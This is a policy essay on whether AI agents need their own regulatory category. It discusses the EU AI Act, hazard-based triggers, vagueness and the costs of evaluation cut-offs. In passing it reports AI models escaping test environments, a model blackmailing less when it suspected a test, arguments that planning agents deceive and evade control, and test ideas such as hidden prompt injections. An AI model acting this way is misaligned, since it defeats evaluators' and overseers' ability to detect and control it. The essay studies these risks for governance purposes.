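### Whether agents need a category of their own

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, thinks the existing law is enough. In The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), she says Europe is "well equipped" and that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models. Scannell disagrees about the testing phase, and the Commission calls the views in its guidance on agents "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that in April the AI Office was still assessing the new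 risks.

On the other side, Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that agents need governance designed for them. One reason, according to Osmond and Jego, is that the Act divides responsibility between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. A deployer can take a freely available model, put it in a loop and connect it to a live database, creating a very different system from anything the model's developer released. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates memory, and it is unclear when drift counts as a substantial modification, which can trigger a new assessment under the Act. The paper concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

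A legal category of agents would be an odd way to fill these gaps, because each gap has a different cause and so needs a different trigger. A duty to contain models during testing should cover every powerful model, because developers can't be sure beforehand which ones will try to escape. Rules about drift should cover any system that changes in use, including a chatbot that remembers its users. A single category would apply some duties to too many systems and others to too few.

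Security may be the best reason to treat agents separately. Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). In February, while the request was still open, NIST (2026) announced an initiative on standards for agents, including how they should identify themselves and prove what their users have authorised them to do. Such standards make no sense for a system that never acts for anyone. But standards writers can define the scope for that purpose alone, for instance as software that uses a person's account on their behalf.

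The existing categories work least well when a modest model runs in a powerful scaffold. Suppose a company lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations change its servers, and leaves it to write and install code overnight. The model is below the compute threshold, and general coding is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act may require little beyond transparency. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, but most of the danger comes from the permissions, and the same model is harmless in a chat window. A rule for this case could use NIST's scope and apply to any system that can make lasting changes outside itself without a person's approval.

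## When a cut-off is worth having for a concept without sharp edges

A regulator doesn't need the word "agent" to write a rule for systems that make lasting changes without a person's approval. Laudan similarly advised asking whether a belief is well founded instead of whether it is scientific. If evaluators already know what a system can change, who can stop it and how it behaves in tests, they might learn nothing more from being told that it is an agent.

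### Asking about hazards instead

The table lists five questions an evaluator could ask instead of "is it an agent?". For each question, it gives a test and the set-ups of one language model that need that test.

| Question | Set-ups | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Do people act on what it tells them? | All four | Ask for advice when flattery would please the user more than the truth |
| Does it fetch material that strangers can write? | Search, approval, unattended | Hide an instruction in a web page or file |
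| Can it send information out? | Search, approval, unattended | Plant a fake password and see where it goes |
| Can it do something that nobody can undo? | Approval, unattended | Make deleting the only backup the quickest way to finish |
| Can it act before anyone checks? | Search, unattended | Compare its behaviour with and without a checker |

Each set-up needs a different set of tests. But search and approval share three of their four tests, even though some definitions of an agent include one and exclude the other.

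Legal scholars have made similar proposals for regulation. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that lawmakers should set what a regulation covers by naming what causes the risk they want to reduce, rather than by using the term "AI". The cause may be a technical approach, a use or a capability. He compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds people of their friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. A loose definition might call both agents, but only the second is likely to need consumer protection rules.

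One capability is rarely enough to define a rule's scope. Schuett points out that industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects but pose very different risks. He therefore combines several elements, as in "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". For agents, a combined scope might be "software that spends money from a customer's account without asking first".

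Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, warn that legal definitions have already covered things they were not written for, and that some laws may treat the paper's human readers as robots. They want laws to regulate behaviour instead of things where possible. Schuett quotes their example of a partly automated car. Nobody needs to decide whether it is a robot, because "what we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior".

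Rules about behaviour also cover incompetent systems. Schuett notes that a definition requiring a system to achieve its goals leaves out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians. A definition of an agent that required effective planning would similarly leave out a system that plans badly and deletes the wrong files.

Laudan admitted that philosophers were still far from answering the questions he preferred, such as when a theory counts as well tested. Some questions about hazards are difficult too. For example, whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on whether the backup works and whether someone notices the deletion before the next backup replaces the old one.

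### Whether the hazards come together

A list of hazards can miss dangers that arise only when features combine. For example, a coding system may lack permission to install a program it needs. If it plans well but gives up easily, it will report the problem and stop. If it is persistent but can't plan, it will keep trying the same command. A system that plans, persists and treats the missing permission as an obstacle might find and use another program that has the permission. An evaluator who tested planning and persistence separately would record two useful abilities and could miss this danger. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten features make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

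The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds helps to show when a general category is worth keeping for this reason. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is organised as well as how people find it convenient to sort things. Boyd argues that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together, although no member needs to have them all. The measles virus, for example, causes fever, a cough and a rash, but a patient without the cough can still have measles. A doctor who sees some of the symptoms can expect others and watch for complications.

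Wittgenstein's account of games doesn't support such predictions, because it doesn't require anything to cause the features of games to occur together. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, draws this contrast between Boyd's theory and family resemblance, and calls the theory the best recent contribution to the subject. If agents form the kind of cluster Boyd describes, an evaluator who finds planning and persistence in a system has reason to expect hazards that nobody has listed.

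Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if nobody can interrupt the work, so a system that plans far ahead plausibly has a reason to avoid interruption. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable systems. This is plausible, because such a system would have reason to behave well until the test was over. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build these systems, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

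If Cohen and colleagues are right, testing for one hazard at a time will fail for the most dangerous systems, and regulators will need a category they can apply before any test. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's ratings of risk and autonomy often diverged, and models with tools refused fewer harmful requests even when they did little planning, so at least one hazard appears without the rest of the cluster. On the other side, the models that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 combined tool use, many steps of work and disregard for limits. People detected those escapes, but Cohen and colleagues worry about systems capable enough to hide such behaviour.

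The features of agents may also occur together for commercial reasons. Developers add tools, memory and long unattended runs to the same products because customers want the combination. Hacking argued that people change in response to how others classify them, and AI products can change for a similar reason. If a law imposed duties on any product with both memory and tools, some developers would start selling the two separately. A correlation that comes from product design could disappear soon after a rule began to rely on it, whereas one that comes from long-term planning itself should last.

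If "agent" failed Boyd's test, we would lose the best reason to treat the label as a warning of unknown hazards. The category could still be useful, since Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) object in *Scientific kinds* that Boyd's theory neglects many of the kinds scientists use.

Evaluators can partly deal with combinations without a yes-or-no definition by giving the whole system long, realistic tasks with all its features switched on. Even the ban that Cohen and colleagues propose depends on how capable a system is and how far ahead it plans, which are both matters of degree. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents by their sequences of autonomous actions, uses the extent to which a system operates autonomously because computing power is a poor guide to risk. That would rank systems, but a regulator would still have to choose how long a sequence is too long.

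### Where the comparison with science fails

Laudan required a definition of science to fit the way people already use the word. He noted that Plato and Aristotle could largely stipulate what it meant, because there were few developed sciences in their time. Lawmakers can still stipulate what a word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending to, but can adopt that meaning for a special purpose. Someone who admits to departing from ordinary usage no longer has to defend the sharp cut-off as the true one. People can then judge it by whether it is simple, fits most clear cases and proves useful.

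Lawmakers are not completely free to define terms as they like, though. Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Some of these are legal obligations. EU law must be proportionate and let people know their duties, and American courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess what it means. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI cover far too much and are very imprecise. A regulator could avoid some confusion by inventing a term such as "covered system", which does not suggest a theory of agency.

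Calling a system an "agent" also does less damage than calling a belief "unscientific". The term does not imply that a system is better or worse than others, and companies use it to advertise their products. A definition of an agent may therefore need less justification than Laudan demanded for a criterion of science, at least if meeting the definition triggers only a light duty such as registration.

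Systems are also easier to change than bodies of belief. An evaluator can run a system a thousand times with a tool and a thousand times without it, and the developer can then remove the tool. Astrologers can't remove the planets from astrology in the same way. But AI systems are harder to test in one respect because, unlike theories, they can detect that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in the runs where it classified the situation as a test.

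### The paradox of the heap

One argument against any cut-off is that no small difference can turn a tool into an agent. Take a series of systems that are alike except for how long they run without a person:

A system that runs alone for 1 second is not an agent. If a system that runs alone for n seconds is not an agent, neither is one that runs for n + 1 seconds. Therefore a system that runs alone for 28,800 seconds (eight hours) is not an agent.

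This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that it is usually attributed to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to make one, so a million grains are not a heap either. We can also argue in reverse, starting with a heap of a million grains and concluding that a single grain is a heap.

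Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Some, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so adding one second does turn a tool into an agent somewhere in the series. Others, called supervaluationists, consider every reasonable way of making the word precise. Suppose the reasonable cut-offs for "agent" range from ten minutes to four hours. A system that runs alone for five minutes is an agent by none of them, one that runs for eight hours is an agent by all of them, and one that runs for an hour is a borderline case because it is an agent by only some. Each cut-off makes the second premise false, though at a different point in the series.

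On either view, the clear cases remain clear, and the argument gives no reason to treat them alike. A rule can therefore use a cut-off that has no special importance. Williamson (2016) imagines a council charging someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. A large fine might depend on what "heap" means. The council could have banned dumping more than 50 kilograms of sand. People would then know when they faced a fine, even though nobody would think that 49 and 51 kilograms were different kinds of thing.

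Adding an intermediate category such as "semi-agent" replaces one unclear boundary with two, one between tools and semi-agents and another between semi-agents and agents. According to the encyclopedia's article on vagueness, further intermediate categories only delay the need to draw a line.

A cut-off can also protect against a practical version of the paradox. The article on the sorites quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make. Suppose a developer gives a system one new permission every week, and each change is too small to justify a full evaluation. After a year the system has 52 new permissions and nobody has evaluated it. Requiring a full evaluation after every tenth permission would prevent this, even though the choice of ten is arbitrary.

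### When precision pays

A vague concept can be given a cut-off, but that doesn't mean the cut-off is worth having. The legal literature on rules and standards deals with this question. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards typically take more work to use, because everyone covered has to interpret them and a court has to apply them to each case.

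It follows that a rule is a better investment the more often people will use it. Suppose that writing a precise definition costs 600 units and writing a general standard costs 100. Each time someone has to decide whether it applies, the definition costs 1 unit and the standard costs 6. After n decisions, the totals are:

Rule: 600 + n
Standard: 100 + 6n

The totals are equal at n = 100, and the rule is cheaper above that. If AI changes so fast that lawmakers have to rewrite the definition every year, each version must be used more than 100 times to be worth its cost.

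Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can find out how it applies to them with little effort or expense. He also separates the question of when a law's content is settled from the question of how complex the law is. People often confuse the two when they argue about sharp lines. A rule can be complicated, as tax rules are, and a standard can be as simple as "be careful". A regulator could publish a formula in advance that combined a system's permissions, running time and access to sensitive data. This would be as much a rule as a single compute threshold, and it could fit the risks better, though developers would take longer to apply it.

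In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with principles for the most advanced AI and making them more specific over time. They warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and can encourage developers to tick boxes. Their recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that people understand the risks poorly, that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, more rules might be better.

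The last assumption is reasonable for a few large AI companies with many lawyers, but much less so for a dental practice that connects a booking system to its patients' records. There are also far more such businesses than frontier developers, so a precise rule would be used more often. A regulator could therefore give small users a short list of permissions that trigger particular duties, and require frontier developers to show that their systems can't escape test environments, without specifying how they must show it.

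Casey and Lemley would leave most decisions about what counts as a robot to courts, which would judge each case by six criteria about how the system functions. Courts can consider details that no legislator foresaw, but they usually act after something has gone wrong, whereas an evaluator has to decide what to test before release. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 law review article, takes a middle position. It observes that few of the bodies trying to regulate AI can define it, and accepts some imprecise definitions that point in the right direction. An imprecise definition could be good enough to help developers work out whom to consult, but probably not to justify a fine.

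### What each choice costs

The value of a line depends on how bad the mistakes are, as an invented case shows. An evaluator has 100 systems and doesn't know which 20 need a full evaluation. Each full evaluation uses 1 unit of resources, and each system that needs one but doesn't get it later causes harm equivalent to m units.

A sharp definition of an agent picks out 14 of the 20 and flags 10 others that did not need evaluation. A graded screen, which scores every system on several features, costs 0.1 units per system. It picks out 19 of the 20 and flags 30 others. The evaluator could also test everything or nothing:

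Test nothing: 20m
Sharp line: 14 + 10 + 6m = 24 + 6m
Graded screen: (100 × 0.1) + 19 + 30 + m = 59 + m
Test everything: 100

| Cost of a miss (m) | Test nothing | Sharp line | Graded screen | Test everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **20** | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | **54** | 64 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 144 | **79** | 100 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 384 | 119 | **100** |

Testing nothing costs least when m is below about 1.7, the sharp line when m is between about 1.7 and 7, the graded screen when it is between 7 and 41, and testing everything when it is above 41. The sharp line therefore works best when mistakes do fairly little harm, which weakens the case for using it to guard against catastrophes.

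These figures assume that a full evaluation always prevents the harm. If it worked only half the time, the two higher crossing points would double, to 14 and 82, because each evaluation would prevent half as much harm. If tests can't reveal the worst tendencies of very capable systems, as Cohen and colleagues argue, testing more of these systems won't help much, and the choice is between restricting them and accepting the risk.

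The graded screen also uses a cut-off, since the evaluator has to decide which scores lead to a full evaluation. Suppose the screen gives a probability, p, that a system needs one. Skipping the evaluation then costs p × m on average and doing it costs 1, so the evaluation is worthwhile when:

p × m > 1, or p > 1/m

If the loss from a miss is 5 units, the evaluator should test every system with a probability above 20%. If it is 20 units, the cut-off falls to 5%. The cut-off depends on the losses, so nobody has to decide where agency begins.

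In practice m also differs between systems. A missed fault in a program that sends meeting reminders does much less harm than one in a program that changes hospital records. The evaluator can use the questions about hazards to help sort systems into groups before choosing a method. Reminder programs would then get a quick check against the cut-off, and every program that can change patients' records would get a full evaluation.

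### Staying below the line

The invented case also assumes that developers do not respond to the line. If crossing it is expensive, some will try to stay below it. Renaming a product, as the publishers of *Of Pandas and People* renamed creationism, gets around a rule only if the rule relies on names, so developers are more likely to change the product itself. A developer might stop training a model just short of the compute threshold and let it reason for longer when people use it, or add an approval button that users press without reading what they are approving.

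Suppose that developers of seven of the 14 systems the line had caught redesign them to fall below it, and the systems remain just as dangerous. The evaluator now does 17 evaluations and misses 13 systems:

Sharp line after avoidance: 7 + 10 + 13m = 17 + 13m

If the graded screen still works as before, the line is now better than the screen only when m is below 3.5, half the previous figure. Testing nothing is better than the line until m reaches about 2.4, so the line is the best choice only in the narrow range between about 2.4 and 3.5.

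If the seven developers instead get below the line by removing the danger, for example by taking away a system's permission to delete files, the rule has worked. The evaluator has seven fewer systems to evaluate and no extra misses, so the total falls from 24 + 6m to 17 + 6m.

This is the best argument for defining a trigger by the hazard itself. The main limitation is that a regulator has to be able to check for the hazard. An inspector can read a list of permissions and see whether a system can delete files, but can't look up its capacity for deception. For hazards like deception, the trigger has to be based on a feature that tends to accompany the danger, and developers can then change that feature without reducing the danger.

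A regulator can discourage developers from designing around a cut-off by keeping the discretion to cover systems that fall below it, as the European Commission can with general-purpose models. Most developers can still rely on the cut-off, but one that has obviously designed around it can't be sure its system will be exempt. However, the regulator has to notice the system first, and if it uses this power often, developers lose the certainty that justified having a cut-off.

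Another remedy is to replace definitions often. Casey and Lemley want any definitions to be short-term, and to come from regulators rather than legislators. A developer has less reason to redesign a product around a definition that may last only a year. But regulators then have to keep writing new rules, and developers who were complying have to check their products again each time.

Another way to weaken the incentive to stay below a line is to increase duties in steps. If crossing a single line adds 1 unit of burden, it is worth almost 1 unit of effort for a developer to stay below it. With five lines that each add 0.2 units, avoiding the next one is worth at most 0.2. This works for duties that can vary in amount, such as how often to audit a system, but a ban on releasing the system is hard to divide into steps.

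Evaluators could also test a random sample of the systems below the line. In the original case, 76 systems are below it and six of them need a full evaluation. Testing a tenth of the 76 would cost 7.6 units and find an average of 0.6 of those six, so it would be worthwhile only if m were above about 12.7, and the graded screen would then be cheaper. Random tests are more useful for detecting whether developers are avoiding the line. After the seven redesigns, testing at the same rate would find an average of 1.3 systems that need a full evaluation, up from 0.6. With numbers this small, it would probably take several rounds of testing to notice the difference.
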